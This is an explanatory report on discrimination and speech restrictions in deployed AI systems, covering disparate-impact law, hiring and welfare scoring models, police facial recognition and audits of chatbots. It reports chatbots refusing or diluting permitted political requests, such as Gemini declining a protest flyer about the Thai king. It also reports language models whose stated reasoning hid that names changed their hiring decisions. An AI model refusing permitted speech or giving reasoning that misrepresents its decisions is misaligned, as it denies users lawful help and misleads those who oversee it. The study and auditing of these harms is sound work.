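# Discrimination and speech restrictions in deployed AI systems: causes, measurement and monitoring

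## What counts as discrimination and as a speech restriction

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, price loans, take down social media posts and answer the public's questions. These systems can give some groups of people worse outcomes than others, and they can keep people from saying or reading things that the law allows. People can rarely detect either harm from a single case.

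An example of the first comes from iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified people (EEOC, 2023). According to the EEOC's complaint, as reported by the trade publication HR Dive, the company immediately rejected a woman who applied with her real birth date, then offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle.

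The second harm appeared in March 2026, in tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and LLMs are large language models, the systems that run chatbots. Its researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand. The model replied that it was "unable to generate content that critiques the King of Thailand" and mentioned lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. The request came from Australia, where Thai law does not apply.

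### Unequal treatment and unequal results

A subgroup is any set of people who share one or more characteristics, such as women over 50 or speakers of one dialect. Some characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, are protected, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic is disparate treatment, and the rule that the EEOC described is a clear example. It also shows why some subgroups should be defined by more than one characteristic. A 57-year-old man would have passed the filter but a 57-year-old woman would not, so women aged 55 to 59 fared worse than women overall or people over 55 overall.

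The complaint in this case alleged only that a form asked for dates of birth and that software applied a cut-off to them, as the law firm Seyfarth pointed out, though press reports often called it an AI case. The case is therefore good evidence that software can discriminate at scale, but we can't infer much from it about systems that learn their rules from data.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. It is harder to spot because the rule does not refer to the group it harms. The idea entered US law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the North Carolina power company had openly kept its Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school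 education for a transfer out. The new rule applied to everyone, but in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

The lower courts found no racial purpose behind the requirement. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding but ruled against the company because the statute also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company had not shown that the requirement was related to the work. White employees hired before the requirement had continued to perform well and win promotions without a diploma, and the company had never seriously studied whether schooling predicted performance. If the jobs had really required a diploma, the same gap would have been lawful; the Court said explicitly that employers need not prefer less qualified people. A disparate-impact claim therefore depends on both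 the size of the gap and the justification for it, and counting how many people in each group are affected can establish only the first.

Software can apply many more neutral-looking rules than a personnel office can. *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, a chart by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists a hiring tool that excludes people by birth year as an example of an illegal practice. It lists a tool that filters people by how near they live to the workplace, which can exclude people of colour, as typically legal but unfair, and includes a caution that legal regimes differ. In the second example, the address is a proxy, meaning information that tracks a protected characteristic closely enough to stand in for it. Under the reasoning in *Griggs*, the legality of the distance filter would depend largely on whether the job needs people who live close by.

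Human rights law makes nearly the same distinction under other names. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes direct discrimination as treating people differently on prohibited grounds. Indirect discrimination means treating them the same in a way that disadvantages a protected group without an objective justification. Governments must avoid both kinds of discrimination and protect people from discrimination by private businesses.

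In the United States the second concept, disparate impact, is now in dispute. Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to the legal news service JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In a June 2026 legal opinion, the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution. It argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that Congress has not amended the statute and that no court had yet taken up the opinion's reading of it. The firm expects EEOC investigations of disparate-impact claims to stop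 or drop sharply, but expects the claims themselves to continue.

### Four ways a yes-or-no decision can turn out

Many automated systems end in a yes-or-no decision, and engineers call these systems classifiers. A "positive" result means that the classifier detected what it was built to detect, whether or not that result is desirable. A filter for abusive posts has four possible outcomes.

| | The post breaks the rules | The post is harmless |
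|---|---|---|
| **The filter flags it** | True positive: abuse comes down | False positive: permitted speech comes down |
| **The filter passes it** | False negative: abuse stays up | True negative: permitted speech stays up |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a system wrongly flags. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 posts in each of two dialects. In each dialect, 100 posts break the rules and the filter catches 80 of them. It also flags 18 of the 900 harmless posts in the first dialect, a false positive rate of 2%, and 90 of the 900 in the second, a rate of 10%. The filter's overall accuracy is about 93%, but harmless posts in the second dialect are five times as likely to be flagged. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each subgroup, would show this difference.

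In this example, the filter causes both harms at once because it restricts speech unequally. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, Marlena Wisniak (2025) of the civil-society group ECNL makes this connection for moderation by language models, describing over-moderation of marginalised groups alongside under-moderation of dominant cultural narratives. She also cites a warning from the US standards agency NIST that people may trust a system to work equally well for everyone, which could leave a subgroup for which it works badly worse off than with no such system.

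Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on what counts as a positive. Chatham House cites 2016 research on an algorithm that predicted whether offenders would commit new crimes. The algorithm often overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for white ones. Here a false positive harms the defendant, who is wrongly predicted to reoffend. When a hiring tool looks for qualified candidates, a false negative harms the applicant by rejecting someone who could have done the job. The employer will probably never discover the error, since nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed.

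### Removals, refusals and omissions

Over-moderation, the false positive in the table, means removing, hiding or blocking content that the applicable rules allow. Whether a removal counts as over-moderation therefore depends on which rules one applies. A platform with a very broad rule can enforce it without error and still take down a great deal of lawful speech, in which case the complaint is about the rule. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, made this kind of complaint about chatbots. It held companies' usage policies to the tests that human rights law sets for states: a restriction must be clear enough for people to follow, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. It found the policies vague and expansive, and concluded that they failed all three tests.

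Chatbots restrict speech mainly through refusals, which are responses that decline all or part of a request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then helps to some extent. It puts failures, such as irrelevant or nonsensical answers, in a separate category. Some responses are harder to classify. When the Oversight Board's researchers asked for satirical poems, they sometimes received verses with no criticism in them. They counted these as refusals, which seems right, since the user did not get the satire they asked for.

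Most refusals have nothing to do with politics. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it lacks the information. Yadav and colleagues use the term "hard censorship" only for explicit refusals caused by the political sensitivity of the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any explicit refusal to answer on a political topic, including error messages and stock replies. The narrower definition is better in principle, because a model that says it has no data on a minor politician may have none. But it is harder to apply, because researchers must judge why the model refused.

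In soft censorship, a chatbot answers the question but omits, distorts or plays down politically sensitive information. Noels and colleagues give the example of a description of Joseph Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. Readers may not notice such an omission, whereas a refusal shows them that something is missing. To count omissions, researchers must first decide what a full answer would contain.

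"Censorship" suggests intent, but Noels and colleagues use the word without requiring it because, they say in a footnote, intent is often impossible to assess. Asking the chatbot does not help much, since the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of its behaviour. Gemini's mention of lèse-majesté laws is therefore some evidence that Google built in a rule about Thailand, but not proof.

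### Whether a private refusal restricts speech at all

Discrimination law applies to private employers, but free-expression law mostly applies only to governments, limiting what they may forbid. On one view, then, Gemini's refusal to write a flyer did not restrict anyone's speech, because Google is a private company and no official stopped the user from writing the flyer by hand or trying another chatbot.

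Companies also claim expressive rights, like a newspaper's right to turn down an article. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, argued in a brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the First Amendment protects AI output. In that case, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a companion chatbot for months, died by suicide. FIRE argues that without constitutional protection, government officials could dictate what chatbots say. Anyone troubled by the flyer case has reason to take this argument seriously, because a state that could require a chatbot to criticise a king could presumably also require it to praise one.

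One argument for treating limits on an AI system's output as speech restrictions is based on the user's rights. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to impart it. A person interviewed for Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) made a similar argument, that heavy restriction narrows the range of perspectives a user can obtain, even when the text is only a machine's answer to a question. The treaty binds states, but under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour those rights when they face conflicting demands, which the Oversight Board takes to include government demands that conflict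 with human rights law. The Board also interprets Principle 19 as extending the responsibility to harms that arise when clients build products on a company's model.

The Board then argues from the UN Human Rights Committee's view that laws penalising criticism of government are incompatible with the treaty. It says a model that follows such a law for a user in Australia spreads an illegitimate restriction to a place where no government imposed it. It adds that users cannot easily switch to another model, because one model may underlie many products and users often cannot tell that it shapes their results.

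This reply has two weaknesses. First, as Wisniak notes, human rights law legally binds states, while businesses have a responsibility to respect it. Critics can use the Guiding Principles as a standard, but users cannot sue under them. Second, the Board concedes that it cannot tell why the models behaved as they did. Skewed training data could produce the same refusals as a deliberate policy.

Much of the disagreement comes from asking at once whether a refusal breaks the law and whether refusals reduce what people can say or read. The answer to the legal question is usually no when no government is behind the refusal. The second question is factual, and tests can help answer it whoever is right about the law. "Speech restriction" is most useful as a name for this reduction, whether or not it is legal. The Future of Free Speech (2025) similarly examines public and private governance of AI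 together, as forces that both shape the space for expression.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Developers can make many of these comparisons before they release a system. The results are useful but go out of date quickly. In *Safe beyond sale*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) note that performance may change when people use a system in a new context or connect it to another tool, such as a web browser, and that developers cannot anticipate many of the uses. They compare AI with medicines, which the US drug regulator continues to monitor for effects on the population after they go on sale.

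The data a system receives also change. An employer that starts to advertise in a new region will receive applications unlike those on which the developer tested its screening tool. Drift usually means a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that alters the system's performance. Guidance from the Biden White House, now archived, asked operators to keep checking for discrimination, partly because of drift and partly because a test may miss inequities that appear only in use.

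A model that passed a discrimination test can later produce a wider gap between groups solely because a setting changed. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. With a cut-off of 60, 60 people in group A and 50 in group B pass, so group B's pass rate is five-sixths of group A's. The employer then has fewer vacancies and raises the cut-off to 70. Now 40 people in group A and 20 in group B pass, so group B's pass rate is half of group A's.

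Chatbot makers also replace the model itself, often several times a year. The Oversight Board warns that its findings apply only to the versions it tested in March 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

Finally, a model is only one part of the process that produces a decision. The Board's researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters to study the models alone, and they say their tests do not simulate what users of an app experience. Noels and colleagues originally collected data from a version of Gemini with nearly all safety filters off, so they repeated the prompts with the default filters on, because people who use the app cannot change those settings. In hiring, a recruiter may interview only the ten highest scorers, or overrule the software for some candidates and not for others, and a test of the scores would not detect either practice.

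The people affected have difficulty noticing any of this. Chatham House observes that individuals usually discover discrimination by comparing their treatment with that of others, and that a complex system making a separate decision for each person can leave them nothing to compare. The applicant to iTutorGroup detected it with a matched-pair test. She submitted two applications that differed only in a sign of group membership and compared the results. It helped that she had to change only one field and that the software had processed her first application immediately.

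## How scoring and prediction systems come to disadvantage subgroups

According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup deliberately programmed its software to reject older applicants. Most scoring systems can produce a disparity between groups without anyone intending it. A developer gathers records of past cases, chooses an outcome to predict and fits a model that converts facts about a new case, called features, into a score. The operator then picks a threshold, and staff handle the cases that score above it. A disparity can enter at any of these steps.

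Three systems are documented well enough to trace how disadvantages to subgroups arise: a risk score for US hospital patients, a model Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, and face-matching software British police use to search custody photographs.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to find patients with complex needs, who then get extra help such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for this help. The developer had left race out of the model. The target, the outcome it predicted, was each patient's future medical costs. This looked like a sensible stand-in for need because sick people generally cost more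 to treat and insurers already hold the figures.

The model predicted costs about as well for Black patients as for white patients, and those with the same score went on to cost about the same. But according to their health records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers traced largely to unequal access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score. The researchers calculated that without this gap in health at the same score, the Black share of the patients put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

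The researchers took the result to the developer, which confirmed it on data from about 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the disparity by 84%, and they began working together on a better version. The repair was simple because the fault lay in one choice, the prediction target. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the fault, which made it hard to find.

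Amsterdam wanted a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, but nobody could define precisely which ones did. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and tested the system for eight months, found that the city had trained it on past investigations. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreign applicants than Dutch ones, the model would have reproduced that bias, and the bias would have counted as accuracy when the model was tested against the same caseworkers' labels.

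### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

The hospital score did not use race, and none of Smart Check's 15 features explicitly recorded gender, ethnic background or another protected characteristic. Leaving out these characteristics may not prevent discrimination. Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all equally creditworthy. Its loan officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender deletes the group column from its records and trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from one feature, the applicant's district.

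| District | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B | Share approved in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 64% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 46% |

If the model approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it approves everyone in the north and no one in the south. Group A's approval rate is then 80% and group B's is 20%. The gap doubles from 30 percentage points to 60, although the model has no information about who belongs to which group.

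Deleting the column did help a little, because a model that had it would have approved all of group A and none of group B. Where a system disadvantages a group only by using the protected characteristic itself, as was apparently the case at iTutorGroup, removing that characteristic eliminates the harm. But most models can also disadvantage a group through other variables. The lender could delete the district as well, but several weak proxies together can reveal group membership even when no single one does, and the operator needs some of them. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check used applicants' income, assets, housing and earlier benefits, which are all relevant to a welfare claim and may all differ between groups.

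According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam's risk score for people on welfare used sensitive information such as their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. The web page *rotterdam risk score* notes that language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Such a test requires data on who belongs to those groups, which a cautious developer deletes. Amsterdam could find the bias in its own model only because it knew the applicants' nationalities.

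### Too few examples, or the wrong mix

If 95 of every 100 training examples come from one group, a pattern that fits that group but not others still gives a low overall error, so training will tend to favour it. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, which are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients dominate the training data. They also cite speech recognition software that consistently performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and warn that its mistakes could enter court records through automatic transcripts.

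Training data can also include plenty of people but the wrong mix of cases. More than half of Amsterdam's training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such records is likely to flag too many people. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

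The city took more care than most. Before Smart Check affected anyone, staff ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those that scored above its threshold of 0.56. The city's chosen measure of fairness was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This share was about 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for people with Western ones. (Other measures gave other answers. When the model flagged someone, it was wrong more often if the person was Dutch.)

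The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited an investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite combinations. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and suspicion. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not set out to correct, grew. The city wrote in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and assessed applications better than a member of staff could.

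In mid-2023, the city tested the model on live applications, and the bias changed direction. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and the applications it flagged were barely more likely to merit investigation than those flagged under the old process. The city found these problems in its own pilot results and shelved the project in November 2023.

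Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the surplus of investigations to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer suspect applications than the training data. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting had balanced the errors on one set of applications, but that did not guarantee the same balance for later applicants, or once investigators' judgements had consequences. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain. Because of data protection law, the city ran Lighthouse's tests itself and handed over only totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

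### One threshold for everybody

Much of the disparity in the police system arose from its single similarity threshold, which looks neutral because it is the same for everyone. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a CCTV image. The software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns those whose similarity score is above the threshold. If the suspect is not in the database, every face it returns belongs to the wrong person.

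The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the official test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited through agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, it left the volunteer's own picture out of the database, so any match was false.

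| Person searched for | False match at 0.7 | False match at 0.8 | False match at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |

The same threshold affects groups differently because pictures of two different people get higher similarity scores, on average, in some groups than in others. At 0.8, the software found about 99% of the people in each group who were in the database, but a search for a Black woman who was not in it returned someone else about one time in ten. For white men this almost never happened. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed 13% of the Black subjects, 9% of the white subjects and 2%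 of the Asian subjects who were in the database.

Some of these figures are rough. The test included only 60 Black women, so their false match rate at a threshold of 0.8 could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, given the laboratory's margin of error. News reports of a nearly hundredfold difference between Black and white women rely on a rate of 0.1% for white women, which is based on very few errors. However, the overall gap between white subjects and the other two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

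The test does not establish the cause. The laboratory balanced the database, so an excess of Black faces there cannot be the reason. A shortage of Black women in Cognitec's training data is a plausible cause, but the laboratory did not examine that data. The software was also outdated, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police had version 5.5, while version 5.9 contained a newer algorithm, and Cognitec had completely replaced the component that finds faces.

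Errors also depend on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. Their share fell to 9% when the laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to follow arrest figures. The laboratory rightly concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the software, but the false matches were still out of proportion to arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false matches, Asian men for 7% and 27%, and white men for 69% and 29%.

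### What people do with a score

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, argues that people make the decisions and the software only offers leads. Its *Summary* (2025) of the test says a trained operator must look at every result, an investigating officer then reviews it, and both must look for other evidence. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work.

People also choose the threshold, and in this case they chose it knowing about the bias. The Home Office saw the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister (Jones, 2026). Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem that September and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match dropped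 from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

The forces' concern was justified if most of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. The much steeper fall in real searches could mean that blurred CCTV images score poorly even when the match is right, or that many of the lost matches were the wrong people. Nobody has published how many of the possible matches turned out to be correct, which would settle the question.

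The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office wrote that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities in false matches are large. Such disparities are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as confined to "a limited set of circumstances". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the statement, the ICO's deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing.

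Human review of facial recognition matches can fail in quite basic ways. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer, in Southampton in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent 10 hours in a cell before anyone interviewed him. When he asked officers whether the man in the picture looked like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance. Thames Valley Police conceded that bias in the software might have led to the arrest, but said this was not racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of suggested matches.

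Two cases cannot show how often this happens. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises a broader review that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published in November 2026. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without sufficient checks. They also found that forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Missing records would also make it difficult to count the people the bias has harmed.

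The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and says police can run it at settings with no significant difference between groups. Much will depend on whether police choose those settings, and the ministry said in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page that it issues no guidance on thresholds. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the ministry intends to legislate for an independent oversight body with power to enforce standards.

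### Old decisions in new data

A disparity that remains after all these steps can enter the data used to train the next model. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 welfare applicants, 100 of whom have errors in their forms. Caseworkers check 100 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and find 10 errors and 30 errors. If the agency records everyone else as error-free, the error rate appears to be 1% in group A and 3% in group B. A model trained on those records will direct even more checks to group B, and caseworkers will then find even more errors there.

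Amsterdam avoided this mistake by training Smart Check only on cases that someone had investigated, but the model still learned the caseworkers' judgement about what counted as a problem. The city withdrew Smart Check before its flags could feed into a later version, so the case shows past human decisions entering a model but not a complete feedback loop.

The police database comes closer to one, although past decisions there affect which faces the software searches, not the data it was trained on. Choudhury says his picture was in the database because police mistook him for a suspect in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph, and the software later matched it to the burglary, which led to a second wrongful arrest. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people they had released without charge,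 yet the inspectors in 2026 still found forces holding custody images that they should have deleted. If police wrongly arrest members of one group more often, the database will hold pictures of more innocent people from that group, and even software with equal error rates would then flag more of them.

### Whether the model is fairer than the people it replaces

Defenders of these systems can accept most of this and still object that the alternative is to rely on caseworkers, doctors and detectives, who have biases too. Those biases are harder to measure, because no one can rerun a caseworker on last year's applications. On this view, a model with a known bias is an improvement if the human bias was larger, and developers can at least correct the model's bias.

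The hospital study partly supports this argument. Doctors there made the final decision about who joined the programme, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that they made up for only a small part of the score's bias. A model trained to predict a better target would have reduced the bias far more, though someone first had to discover that the target needed changing.

Amsterdam is a rarer case because the city measured bias in its caseworkers as well as in its model, Smart Check. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones, which differed from the bias in the model's first version. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, and that the reweighted version looked substantially fairer than they did. In the live pilot, however, the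 model's errors fell more heavily on women and on Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers' errors had. It is unknown whether the model was still fairer than the caseworkers, because it did all of the screening during the pilot and there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare.

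## How chatbots treat people differently by name, dialect or identity

The hospital and welfare models used a fixed list of features, so their developers could at least leave one out. A chatbot has no such list and responds to whatever text it receives. In training, a large language model learns which names, spellings and phrases tend to appear alongside which groups of people. Someone who asks for help in a regional dialect therefore gives the model a clue about their background, whether or not they mean to.

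ChatGPT's Memory feature stores details about users for later chats, and users can also write a profile of themselves for ChatGPT to use across chats. A user may also reveal their name by pasting in a résumé. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own product, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

Deleting the name from a résumé does not remove every clue to the applicant's identity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The languages an applicant spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender.

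A chatbot may use such clues to serve people better, for example by choosing simpler words for a 12-year-old. It is much harder to justify rejecting a job applicant because of a name, or withholding a correct answer from someone who left school early.

### Changing one detail and comparing the answers

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a matched-pair test on language models acting as recruiters, using a design borrowed from economists who study human employers. In the best-known of those economists' experiments, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

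For each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States, Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only the names differed, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. The researchers asked each of 14 models whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview, yes or no.

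Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer add nothing to the gap, so the comparison depends on the others. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs. The white-sounding name won 953 of these and the Black-sounding name won 443. The surplus of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If names made no systematic difference, the 1,396 pairs should split roughly in half. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, *b* and *c*, depart from an even split:

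(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it almost certainly doesn't explain a value of 186. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same posting are not. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using each posting as a single unit, and the conclusions held.

Testing many models also required a correction for false alarms. If 14 unbiased models each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 14 tests a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.36% of the time. Two apparent preferences for Black-sounding names, in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, did not meet this stricter standard.

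The table gives the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points. Gaps in brackets are too small to distinguish from chance after the correction.

| Model | White-sounding names' lead over Black-sounding names | Men's lead over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |

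GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model to favour white-sounding names or men. The later models, released up to April 2026, showed either no clear gap or a gap in the opposite direction, of up to 3 points on race and 5.8 on gender. Gao and colleagues suggest the change came from post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had only one model from the earlier period.

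A model can show a small average gap between groups and still change its answers often because of names. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by only 3 percentage points on average, but its answer changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. These figures imply that roughly 2,180 changes favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the white-sounding one, so they mostly cancel out in the average. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so random variation should explain little of this. Many applicants of both races would have lost an interview because of their names.

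### What a matched pair can miss

A name may suggest a social class, religion or decade of birth as well as a race or gender, so a difference in how a chatbot treats Emily and Lakisha might partly reflect class. Using many names per group helps only if the names do not share the same unwanted association.

Some tests put two candidates in one prompt and ask the model to choose, but the model may favour whichever comes first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, in which ties and preferences for one position were comparable to the demographic effects it was meant to measure. Testers can cancel out this preference by running each pair in both orders, or avoid it by showing the model one candidate at a time, as Gao and colleagues did.

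Models might also detect that they are being tested. Gao and colleagues took their test names from lists in famous discrimination studies, which have probably appeared in many models' training data. A model that associates those names with research on racism could treat them more favourably than real applicants' names, and the study does not rule this out.

The prompts were also artificial. Each gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the posting, but didn't describe the work. Real recruiters give a model far more text, which affects the results.

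### When an instruction not to discriminate fails

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to consider race or gender, which earlier studies had found to work. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the same result at first. When they gave models real IT résumés with altered names and one of four anti-bias instructions, the race and gender gaps nearly vanished.

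The researchers then kept the anti-bias instructions but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta's website, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less.

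The preferences remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from the Meta careers page text, although those phrases had seemed an obvious cause. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted this pattern, and a model that passes a test could fail after a small change to the prompt.

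The models' written reasoning did not show that race or gender had affected their decisions. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Reasoning can reveal more in other tasks. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of programming help, found that the models' reasoning referred to users' nationality, gender or experience more often than their final responses did. Such references are useful evidence, but a model may still treat people unfairly when its reasoning contains none.

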